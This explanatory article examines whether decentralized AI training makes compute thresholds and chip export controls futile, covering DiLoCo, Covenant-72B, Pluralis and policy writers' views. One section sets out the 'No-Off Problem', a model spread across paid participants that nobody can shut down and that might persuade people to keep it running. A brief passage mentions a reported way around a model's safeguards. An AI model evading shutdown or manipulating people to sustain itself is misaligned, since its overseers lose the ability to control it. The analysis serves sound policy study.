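# The argument that decentralized AI training makes compute regulation futile

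## Training compute, the rules built on it, and training across distant machines

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the chips and data centers it needs. Governments do this mainly through laws that place duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train, and through export controls that limit who may buy advanced chips. Both kinds of rule took shape when a company normally trained a large model in one place, on thousands of chips wired closely together. Engineers have since trained language models on machines in different cities and on different continents. The futility argument holds that because developers can spread training over many scattered machines, rules based on compute cannot achieve their aim.

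### Counting training compute

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. A developer trains it by running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve slightly each time. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the compute used for a task to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

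Researchers estimate the total with a short formula that goes back to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which runs text through the model, takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses the same split, 2ND for the forward pass and 6ND for both passes together. Text that goes through training twice is counted twice in D. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters on any one token, N includes only those parameters.

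*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) includes a table of efficient combinations of model size and training data. It pairs 10 billion parameters with 219.5 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 6 × 10^10 × 2.195 × 10^11, or about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It also pairs 1 trillion parameters with 26.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.59 × 10^26 FLOP, a little above the 10^26 that lawmakers have often chosen as a threshold. The larger model has a hundred times the parameters and about 120 times the training text, so it takes roughly 12,000 times the compute. The European Commission's guidelines also treat compute as a combined measure of model size and dataset size, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI).

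One can also calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the chips' combined speed by their running time and by the share of their capacity that does useful work. Like the formula, this calculation doesn't include the chips' location. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, describes an enormous hypothetical future run for which both calculations are possible. By the formula, training a model with 4 trillion active parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP. Chips with a combined speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, working at 30 percent of capacity for 100 days, deliver about 5.2 × 10^28 FLOP.

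There is no agreed standard for what counts toward a model's training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training (the long first stage of training on general text) and leave out earlier test runs and later refinements.

### The case for governing compute

Lawmakers became interested in training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. The paper, written by researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, makes a general case for governing AI by controlling compute.

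AI development needs chips, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, and once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and the paper lists four properties that make them useful for regulation.

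AI chips are detectable, at least in bulk. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking, and needs a building with permits and a large power connection. The chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep other people from using it, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to everyone else. They are quantifiable, since an official can count them and look up their speed and memory. They also come from a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center GPU design when the paper appeared.

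Scattered training affects these properties unequally. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that detectability might suffer if training across many data centers, or on lower-quality chips, became more viable. The other properties depend much more on the chip than on the building that houses it. A chip in a small data center still has a known speed and an owner who can refuse access, and it was still made in one of the same few factories. Consumer graphics cards are a harder case because individuals already own so many of them.

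To protect privacy, Sastry and colleagues want governments to exempt small-scale computing and concentrate on industrial quantities of data center chips. That seems sensible for nearly every purpose, but a network pooled from many small holdings would consist of exactly the machines they would exempt. Finding a data center alone doesn't reveal what its owner runs there, so they also discuss reports from cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity.

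### Thresholds and export controls

A compute threshold is a quantity of FLOP written into a rule. A developer who exceeds it takes on duties, such as notifying the government, testing the model for dangerous capabilities or protecting it against theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using the threshold to pick out models for a closer look, not to decide whether they are dangerous. Thresholds are practical because a developer plans N and D in advance and so knows before training whether the model will exceed the limit, a cloud provider's bills for chip-hours allow a check afterwards, and universities and small firms stay far below the limit. But compute measures risk only roughly. Refinements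 after training can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would. Better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. Most thresholds apply to a single model, but others apply to a group of connected chips or to one customer's use of a cloud provider.

Export controls apply at an earlier stage, to the sale of hardware. A government forbids companies to sell certain chips, or the machines that make them, to buyers in particular countries, or it requires a license for each sale. Nobody has to count FLOP or know what the buyer would have trained. Export controls depend on excludability and on the concentrated supply chain, which leaves a government only a handful of sellers to supervise. Sastry and colleagues point to US controls on chipmaking equipment as a sign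 of this leverage. A threshold generally lets a developer train as large a model as it likes if it meets the duties, while an export control is meant to keep some buyers from getting the computing capacity at all. Scattered training would have to keep a model from being counted to defeat a threshold, whereas to defeat an export control it would have to make up for chips that a country could not buy.

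### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than one chip could do in a useful time, so developers divide the work. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process a different part of a batch of text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list with one number for every parameter that indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The groups exchange and average their gradients, then apply the same change to every copy before starting the next batch. Without this exchange, the copies would soon diverge into different models.

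Each exchange involves a lot of data because the gradient is about as large as the model. The exchange happens at every step, and Epoch AI's hypothetical run would take about 1.8 million steps. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses round numbers to illustrate the delay. Suppose that processing a batch takes 4 seconds. In a data center where the exchange takes 1 more second, communication takes up a fifth of the training time. Over the public internet, the exchange might take 60 seconds, so the chips would do useful work for 4 seconds out of every 64, or 6.25 percent of the time.

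A company with enough money can solve this with better cables. Epoch AI calculates that dedicated fiber between 23 sites could carry the data exchanged in its hypothetical training run for about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Each link would need about thirty times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Anyone without such a network has to send less data.

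### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method of sending much less. They worked at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. In their vocabulary a "worker" is a group of chips in one place that holds one copy of the model. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. Every worker starts from an identical copy of the shared model and has its own portion of the training text.
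2. Each worker trains its copy alone for a number of steps, H, in the ordinary way. These are the inner steps. In the main experiment H was 500, and during those 500 steps the workers exchanged nothing.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records how far, and in which direction, the inner steps moved its copy.
4. The workers send in their differences, and the system averages them.
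5. A second procedure, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared model.
6. All workers take the updated model as their new starting point, and the next round begins.

Suppose a parameter is 10.0 when a round starts, and two workers finish the round with values of 9.0 and 9.4. The differences are 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8. Plain averaging would make the new shared value 9.2. DiLoCo instead treats the 0.8 as if it were a gradient and applies it with momentum, so the size of the change also depends on how the parameter moved in earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging and got clearly worse models. If H is 1 and the inner optimizer is the simplest kind, DiLoCo becomes ordinary data parallelism, so it is best understood as a loosened version of that method. In Kryś and colleagues' example, workers that communicate once every 500 steps compute for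 about 33 minutes per minute of communication, which keeps the chips busy over 97 percent of the time.

The main experiment used a model of 150 million parameters and eight workers. The team first trained the model conventionally for 24,000 steps and then ran DiLoCo for 128 rounds of 500 steps. They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and compute reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. A single worker that trained for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

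DiLoCo does not reduce the total computation needed for training. Eight workers did eight times the computation of one, and C = 6ND applies to the total as it would in a single building. Each worker also needs enough closely connected chips to train a whole copy of the model, so the method replaces one large cluster with several smaller ones. The models in the 2023 experiments had only 60 to 400 million parameters.

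Later versions removed other obstacles. In the original method, workers communicate rarely but have to send the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends different parts at different times, so it can use a slower connection. Both still required all workers to keep in step, so one slow or broken site could hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) dropped that requirement by having a central program merge updates from whichever workers are ready. Models trained this way matched ordinarily trained ones at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. The reported run that used the most compute trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, which by the formula took 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about one three-thousandth of 10^26.

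### Distributed and decentralized training

The same techniques are used in two different kinds of project, and Kryś and colleagues propose separate names for them. In what they call distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, across more than one data center. The usual motive is electricity, since several sites with moderate power connections are easier to find than one with a very large connection.

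In decentralized training, many independent owners contribute machines and connect them over the internet. An example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters from the start-up Prime Intellect, which was trained on chips on different continents that exchanged updates about every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training more strictly, as training without any central coordinating entity, and found in 2025 that no project fully met this definition. Either a single server merged the updates, or an organization assigned the work and monitored the machines. INTELLECT-1 still differs from GPT-4.5 in who supplied the hardware.

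Many authors use one word for both distributed and decentralized training. Engineers long called any training on more than one chip "distributed", which now describes every large model. Sastry and colleagues write "decentralized" in their footnote about training across many data centers, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's article has "decentralized" in its title, although its 23 sites belong to a single imagined company with its own fiber network. The difference matters considerably for regulation. A distributed run has one developer on whom a law can place duties, and each of its sites may be as large as a power station's spare output allows. A decentralized run may have hundreds of contributors in several jurisdictions, none of whom holds much hardware. Epoch AI's calculation shows what a very rich company could do with its own cables. The article expressly excludes training over the ordinary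 internet, which Epoch AI thinks is unlikely to produce frontier models.

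## What the futility argument claims and who makes it

People who build or fund decentralized training networks have written a lot about why such networks are possible and why the world needs them, but far fewer have claimed that the networks make regulation useless. Critics of AI regulation sometimes call compute rules useless for different reasons. The fullest statement of the argument from someone writing about policy is Dean Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in 2024. It appeared soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of very large models.

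### Dean Ball's essay

Ball already distrusted compute thresholds for reasons unrelated to where the chips are. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies, and lawmakers have to raise it to exempt them. Meanwhile, developers learn to get more out of the same compute, so a raised threshold misses small models that can do what only the largest could do before. For example, he writes that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters when it launched in March 2023, and that models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks eighteen months later. He also points to o1, an OpenAI model that gives better answers when it has more time to reason. SB 1047 would probably not have covered either of the two versions of o1 then available, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models.

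Decentralized training gave Ball a further reason. He used the term for one developer training a model across several data centers, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed training. He mentioned a harmless motive, spreading the demand for electricity, but also asked how many ways there are to divide 10^26 operations and imagined a run spread over thousands of locations. In the most extreme case, training would resemble Folding@home, where volunteers lent their personal computers' spare capacity to simulate how proteins fold. A government would have trouble seeing the full size of such a run, and a rule requiring data centers to check large customers' identities might not help if it applied only above a set amount of compute. Ball was not very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would take advantage of this; he had some other actor in mind.

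Ball qualifies nearly every step. He calls the Folding@home case unlikely, and when a reader objected that training on laptops is very different from training across data centers, he agreed. He replied in the comments on Hyperdimensional that he had wanted to cover both but did not think the laptop version likely. The essay also lists what nobody knew at the time: whether a run could span data centers belonging to different companies, how many sites it could use, how close together they had to be, and whether different kinds of chips could work together. INTELLECT-1 settled the question of distance late that year, at least for a model of its size.

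Ball relies mostly on incentives. Large companies would like to pool their sites and ease their power problems. Start-ups could share chips, and so could universities, most of which have a few hundred GPUs at best. Chinese developers have to make the most of limited hardware because of US export controls. Ball reasons that when almost everyone in a field would gain from progress in one direction, it is usually safe to bet on progress. He adds, "How far that progress will go is anyone's guess." These incentives are a good reason to expect continued research, but they don't indicate whether decentralized training will work at 10^26 FLOP or only at a thousandth of that.

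Ball considers thresholds a perfectly reasonable way to pick out the models that the four largest AI companies would train over the next couple of years, but he suspects that governments will need something different for any lasting policy. He comes closer to a general claim of futility when he writes that policymakers should assume by default that they do not control AI. He bases this on the idea that AI is a discovery about nature and not a product, and decentralized training plays little part in his reasoning.

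A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional went much further than Ball, arguing that the same advances threaten nearly all compute governance, and with it most of the rules that a government could enforce against someone who refuses to comply. The reader supported regulation and saw the spread of decentralized training as a reason for alarm. In the reader's view, if a company will not carry out safety tests, shutting down its data center is a much milder step than jailing its employees. The reader added that ideas are hard to control, as are people who work for a foreign military, whereas chips have no rights that anyone needs to respect.

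### What the builders say

In August 2024 Nous Research, a start-up that publishes open language models, announced DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), a training method that reduces communication between GPUs. According to VentureBeat, an ordinary method needed 74.4 gigabytes of traffic per training step in Nous's test, while DisTrO needed 86.8 megabytes, 857 times less. The test used a model of 1.2 billion parameters and 32 H100s, each of which held the whole model. Nous had not yet fully explained how the method worked and did not know whether the saving would grow or shrink in larger models.

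Nous presented DisTrO as a way for researchers to work without "relying on a single company to manage and control the training process." Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous explained the motive on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (2024). Meta had let anyone download its Llama models, and much of the open-source community built on them. Quesnelle asked, "What if we don't get Llama 4?" Nous did not have the 20,000 H100s that he thought it would need to make a replacement, but it had supporters who were willing to lend their own GPUs. His case for decentralized training is that a company might stop publishing its models, which has little to do with regulators.

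Other builders and advocates make a similar case. Gensyn's *GPT@home* promises lower costs, open research and a share of ownership for contributors. A 2026 opinion article in Fortune proposes an open network for AI computing modeled on Bitcoin, arguing that businesses that depend on a few providers are vulnerable whenever those providers change their terms.

Alexander Long, of the start-up Pluralis, has given the most developed account of a network without an owner. In July 2024, in *Decentralized Training Looms*, he wrote that there was "no core technical blocker" to decentralized training and that Pluralis wanted to create an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the few companies that dominate the field. That December he published a workshop paper, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. "Protocol learning" is his name for a system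 in which people contribute computing power to a training run and receive part ownership of the model in return.

Long thinks payment is essential because volunteers have never supplied enough computing power. The volunteer project Folding@home peaked in March 2020 at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, with more than 2 million devices. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would deliver almost 300 times as much. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what those 350,000 chips would draw. Long infers that a network with the right incentives could exceed any single company's computing capacity by orders of magnitude. The comparison shows that payment can draw enormous amounts of electricity into one system, but not that the system could train a model, since Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point operations, as Long notes,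 and miners have no gradients to exchange.

He is candid about what was missing. A decentralized network would have to

- run over ordinary internet connections,
- split up a model too large for any one machine,
- let machines join and leave at will,
- withstand contributors who try to sabotage the run, and
- combine machines of very different speeds.

Researchers had achieved each of these separately, but no system had combined all five, let alone on a model of 100 billion parameters or more. A network that pays for work also needs an efficient way to check that contributors have done it, and no effective method existed for models of that size. Long regards all of this as unfinished engineering and sees no theoretical barrier.

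### The No-Off Problem

A share in the network would be worth nothing as payment if anyone could download the finished model and run it more cheaply in an ordinary data center. Long therefore also wants the model's parameters to stay split among the participants, so that nobody holds a complete copy and people can use the model only through the network.

As a result, a dangerous model would be hard to shut down, which Long calls the core risk of the approach. When one company runs such a model, a few people can cut the power. In Long's network, the model keeps running as long as enough machines stay connected to hold all of its parts. To stop it, the participants would all have to withdraw within a short time and give up their income, and new participants would have to turn down the same income. A model capable of influencing people might even persuade more of them to join.

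Long finds one possible emergency way to stop a decentralized training run. If the network checks contributions only occasionally and fines anyone it catches submitting false work, outsiders who thought the run dangerous could spend a lot of money joining repeatedly and feeding it bad gradients. This would stop working if the network's engineers found the check they were looking for, one that is near-perfect and takes little compute. Physically disrupting the communication lines might then be the only option left.

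Long never concludes that regulation is futile. He argues that his kind of network would reduce the risks of advanced AI overall, because its training data and methods would be public and nobody could extract the parameters and retrain them for harmful purposes. He questions the legitimacy of present regulation because the few countries where companies develop large models can set the rules for them, while most users live elsewhere and had no say. He also expects participants to govern their model responsibly, which seems to conflict with the incentives he describes, since they earn money only while the model runs.

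Long's paper has the most serious implications for regulators of all the builders' texts, because the No-Off Problem extends beyond training. If a government gave up on compute thresholds and regulated the release or use of models instead, it would still want someone who could withdraw or change a model when ordered to, and Long's design deliberately leaves no one able to do that.

The founders of Prime Intellect, Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann, argue for wide access to AI in *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an early 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They think the greatest danger is a very powerful AI that only a few states, companies and individuals can use. The host, Nathan Labenz, makes the stronger claim about regulation. He says governments will have great difficulty preventing or controlling decentralized AI without extremely draconian measures,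 and he finds the prospect partly frightening. He grants that it might remain very hard to gather enough compute to train a large model from scratch. He changed his estimate because of the growing use of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. That stage suits scattered machines better, but it needs an existing model to start from.

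### After the order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The department let some American companies and agencies back in after two weeks and lifted the controls after nearly three, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The order used export control law, but it restricted access to finished models, not to chips or training compute.

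Jake Brukhman responded on X the next day. He is the founder of CoinFund, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency projects, and an early investor in decentralized AI who had commented on a draft of Long's first essay. In the post, part of which Live Bitcoin News reproduced, he described AI models as a centralizing force and a prime target for government control. He proposed public AI on decentralized networks as the remedy. "The answer is simple," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Stephanie in *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk*: "there is enough commodity GPU compute in the world to compete on the frontier." In his view, developers would only need new training methods to use it. Otherwise, he warned, AI might fall under "censorship and unilateral government control." Brukhman argues that decentralized training can succeed and that the world needs it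 as a counterweight to governments. That is different from arguing that government rules on compute cannot work.

Six weeks later, on July 27, he published *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) in the online magazine Fair Observer. He wrote that "a data center can be outspent, sanctioned, or seized," but that nobody could do this to a worldwide network of millions of laptops, phones and servers. Of all the proponents' statements, this is the closest to a claim that nothing governments do can work. As evidence of progress, he cites a 72-billion-parameter model from earlier in the year and a Pluralis run in June that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs, some of them in gaming computers. He accepts Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's remark that decentralized training is still behind the frontier, but expects the gap to close. He adds that models for particular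 fields, such as biology or materials science, do not need a frontier company's resources.

Training networks so far have used thousands of GPUs, so a network of millions of laptops and phones that nobody can seize is still a prediction. A government also might not have to seize the machines. Brukhman's network would pay its contributors in digital tokens, and a government could identify and act against the companies that write the software and trade the tokens. Galaxy (2026), an investment firm friendly to these projects, told its clients on June 15 that tokens connected with decentralized training had risen in price after the order, but that the training networks remained orders of magnitude behind the frontier and risked becoming a target for regulators. It added that a customer who only wants protection against a sudden shutdown can download an open model and run it privately, without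 any decentralized training. Galaxy discloses that it may hold financial interests in such assets, so it had little reason to understate the networks' prospects.

### Critics who argue from something else

The AI researcher François Chollet used the word "pointless" in objecting to compute limits, which makes him an obvious person to quote for the futility argument, but his objection does not depend on decentralized training. In a November 2023 remark preserved on the programmer Willison's blog, he compared limits on the size or compute of AI models to limits on the size of databases or the number of transistors in a device, and said they would not age well. He thought that reckless uses of AI and monopolistic behavior by some providers might need regulation, but that the technology itself did not. His objection is that compute caps aim at the wrong thing, and it would apply equally if developers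 trained every model in a single building.

A 2026 Lawfare article calls US chip controls a cautionary tale for another reason. Three years of tightening restrictions did not open a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI. The gap narrowed as DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models approached the frontier at a fraction of the cost. The article attributes the failure to what Chinese companies achieved despite the restrictions, and possibly because of them. That may be a good argument against the controls, but it has little to do with training across many locations.

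Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, opposes much of what advocates of AI regulation want, but he thinks hardware is by far the easiest thing to restrict. In *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a response to the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, he agrees with them about chips. He argues that anyone can order a single GPU from Amazon, but buying a great many requires a deal with one of two or three major suppliers. Renting from a cloud provider only shifts the problem of obtaining hardware to the provider. But a government that wanted to regulate "algorithms" would have to threaten people with arrest for posting papers or code, which he considers neither legally nor politically feasible.

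Chau even considers a neutral limit on compute a fair compromise. A limit on total FLOP would apply equally to every company, while an agency that grants licenses could favor established companies over start-ups. But he doesn't expect legislators to adopt a neutral limit, and he fears that an official registry of chips would be the first step toward wider control. His concern is what governments would do with control over hardware, whereas the futility argument predicts that they won't achieve it. Chau does not consider scattered training in the essay, and his point about large orders applies less well to a network of GPUs that individuals have already bought. Still, the essay shows that someone can oppose most AI regulation without believing that compute rules are unenforceable.

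### The four premises

None of these writers sets the futility argument out step by step. To get from scattered machines to the failure of all regulation, one needs four premises:

1. Scattered machines can train models that matter.
2. Compute rules would not see or reach such training.
3. A rule that developers can evade in this way is pointless.
4. Governments have no better point of control.

The first premise is about engineering, and its meaning depends on which models "matter". A model might matter because it is at the frontier, because it is very good in one sensitive field, or because it is an improved version of a powerful model that was already available. Brukhman appeals to both frontier and specialized models in the same article, while Labenz has improved versions of existing models in mind. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers only models that take an enormous amount of compute to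 train. It would miss a small but capable biology model whether the model was trained on a decentralized network or in one data center. Such a case would show that the threshold is a poor measure of danger, as Ball already thought, rather than that decentralized training had defeated it.

The first two premises also have to be true of the same kind of training. Distributed training easily meets the first, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4.5, but not the second, because regulators would have few owners to watch. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even when it is spread over several locations. Decentralized training fits the second premise better, since a government might well struggle to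 track thousands of small contributors, but the models they have trained together are much smaller. Someone who supports the first premise with OpenAI's example and the second with home computers has not described any training that would both matter and escape the rules. Kryś and colleagues report that policy discussions often conflate the two kinds of training. Ball's essay moves from one to the other within a paragraph, though he does say the extreme case is unlikely.

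If both premises hold for the same kind of training, compute rules have a gap that important models could pass through. In an article on training over the internet, Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on such training staying far behind the frontier, and that regulators might have to scramble to catch up if that changed. Someone could accept all of this and conclude that lawmakers should rewrite the thresholds, supervise chip sales more closely, or tolerate the gap.

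The argument needs its third premise to conclude that a gap in compute rules makes them fail. A training run cannot prove this premise, because it concerns a rule's purpose and how much evasion the rule can tolerate. Proponents mostly do not argue for it. The closest any of them comes to a defense is Ball's warning that attempts to control AI could end like the "War on Drugs." Together, the first three premises imply that rules based on compute cannot achieve their aim, but not that laws about the release or use of AI would fail.

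The strong version of the argument, that nothing can work, also needs the fourth premise. Long's No-Off Problem gives that premise some support, since a model that nobody can switch off would also be hard to regulate after its release. Chau's belief that software and research are much harder to restrict than hardware could support it too. But the fourth premise helps the futility argument only in combination with the third. If hardware were the best point of control, and evasion weakened the rules without making them worthless, a government that wanted to regulate AI would have good reason to keep its compute rules and repair them where it could. Ball's alarmed reader and a convinced opponent of regulation could agree that compute is the main means of enforcement and still disagree about what to do next.

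The weak version is only that present thresholds will not last. It does not require the third or fourth premise, and it can hold without the first. Cheaper compute and better algorithms were enough to convince Ball of this version, so he would have held it even if nobody had ever trained a model across two buildings. Proof that decentralized networks will always remain small would therefore leave most of his case intact. Each small model that matches an older, larger one supports Ball's claim but not Brukhman's, which requires a network large enough to compete with the biggest data centers.

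## Whether decentralized networks can train frontier models

Brukhman's prediction that scattered GPUs will compete with the largest data centers could prove wrong if ordinary internet connections are too slow for the traffic of a large training run, or if decentralized networks never gather enough chips. In December 2025, after reviewing more than 100 papers, Epoch AI concluded that slow connections probably won't prevent a frontier-scale run over the internet, but that the networks are unlikely to assemble that much compute this decade. The runs reported since then fit this conclusion, though some of Epoch AI's figures look too favorable to the networks.

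### Five thousand years over a home connection

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, if every machine had such a connection and the developer changed nothing else about the training method. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. In ordinary data parallelism, each machine sends and receives one number per parameter at every step. If each number takes 32 bits, the time per step is

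2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.

Repeating this exchange 235,000 times would take about 5,000 years, not counting the training itself. On the same connection, machines that had to finish each exchange within ten minutes could train a model of at most about 600 million parameters.

Nobody would train a model this way over the internet, and low-communication methods remove most of the 5,000 years. Exchanging data every 500 steps, as DiLoCo originally did, would cut the time to ten years. Sending each value in 4 bits instead of 32 would divide that by eight, to about 15 months. (Epoch AI says this kind of rounding reduces traffic by a factor of only two to four, which would be right for values that start at 16 bits.) Also limiting each exchange to the most important quarter of the values would leave about four months of traffic, much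 of which the machines could send while they trained.

No one has used all these savings together on a model of that size, and the models in the original DiLoCo experiments were more than a thousand times smaller. But the savings come from different sources, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that DiLoCo-like methods and compression can probably be combined.

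Communicating less often is not enough for large models. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider a 100-billion-parameter model trained on three clusters connected at 1 gigabit per second, much faster than a home upload. A full exchange between the clusters takes 533 gigabytes of traffic and 1.18 hours. If each training step lasts one second, 500 steps take about eight minutes, so even clusters that communicated only once every 500 steps would leave their chips waiting most of the time.

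### How Covenant-72B compressed its updates

The largest demonstration so far is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that the start-up Covenant AI trained over the internet with outside participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes how they reduced the traffic. Each participant, or "peer", trained alone for 30 steps and then calculated how much its parameters had changed, as in DiLoCo. It divided most of these changes into chunks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each chunk, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. A chunk therefore needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Since the peers also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent full gradients at every step. Each peer stored what it had left out and added most of it to its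 next update, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

The peers trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, which kept their chips busy 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1, with a model one-seventh the size, had taken more than eight minutes per exchange and kept its chips busy about 82 percent of the time. The 110 Mbps limit that Lidin and colleagues report doesn't quite fit the 70-second average, because by their own compression figures each peer would have had to upload about 2 gigabytes per round, which takes more than two minutes at that speed. Either the peers had faster connections, or some of the traffic overlapped with training. The compression is impressive either way, but it doesn't show that a home connection would have been enough.

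### Splitting the model between machines

In DiLoCo and Covenant-72B, every participant holds a complete copy of the model. That excludes gaming computers from any large run, because a good graphics card has perhaps 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory and a model of 72 billion parameters takes up several times as much. The alternative is pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only a few of the model's layers, runs text through them, and passes the intermediate result to the next machine. The corrections then travel back through the machines in reverse order.

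Pipeline training becomes easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the computation each machine does, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. Epoch AI cites this "square-cube law" as a reason to expect that pipelines can work over slow connections.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe the system that Pluralis, Long's start-up, built on this principle. In May and June 2026 the company used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages. Several machines held copies of each stage, and a routing program sent each piece of text through one machine per stage, avoiding any that had failed. The team compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Every 20 steps, machines with copies of the same stage averaged a random 5 percent of their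 parameters without pausing training. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, but the model's training error stayed close to that of a conventionally trained reference model.

Slow connections therefore look like a solvable problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) extends Epoch AI's earlier analysis of linked data centers to smaller sites and slower links, and makes the same point in general terms. Computing speed, rather than bandwidth, limits the run if machines train alone for long enough and communicate in the background.

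### What the savings cost

Training can make poor progress even when chips are busy nearly all the time. When machines train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. This loss grows with the number of copies. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an early attempt to reproduce DiLoCo across two continents, kept its chips busy 90 to 95 percent of the time, but in a fairly short test, eight workers made less progress per operation than ordinary training did.

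Using later experiments by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Eight nodes is three doublings, so each doubling divides the effective compute by about 1.145 (the cube root of 1.5). Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 nodes, which is about 13.3 doublings, and 1.145 to the power of 13.3 is about 6. A network of that size would thus need about six times as many operations as a single data center to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and 10,000 is more than a thousand times the largest number of nodes in the comparison, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

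Pipelines use hardware less efficiently. Pluralis's network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a centralized system of H100s with the same rated computing power would have, so it needed about 1.6 times the hardware capacity for the same work.

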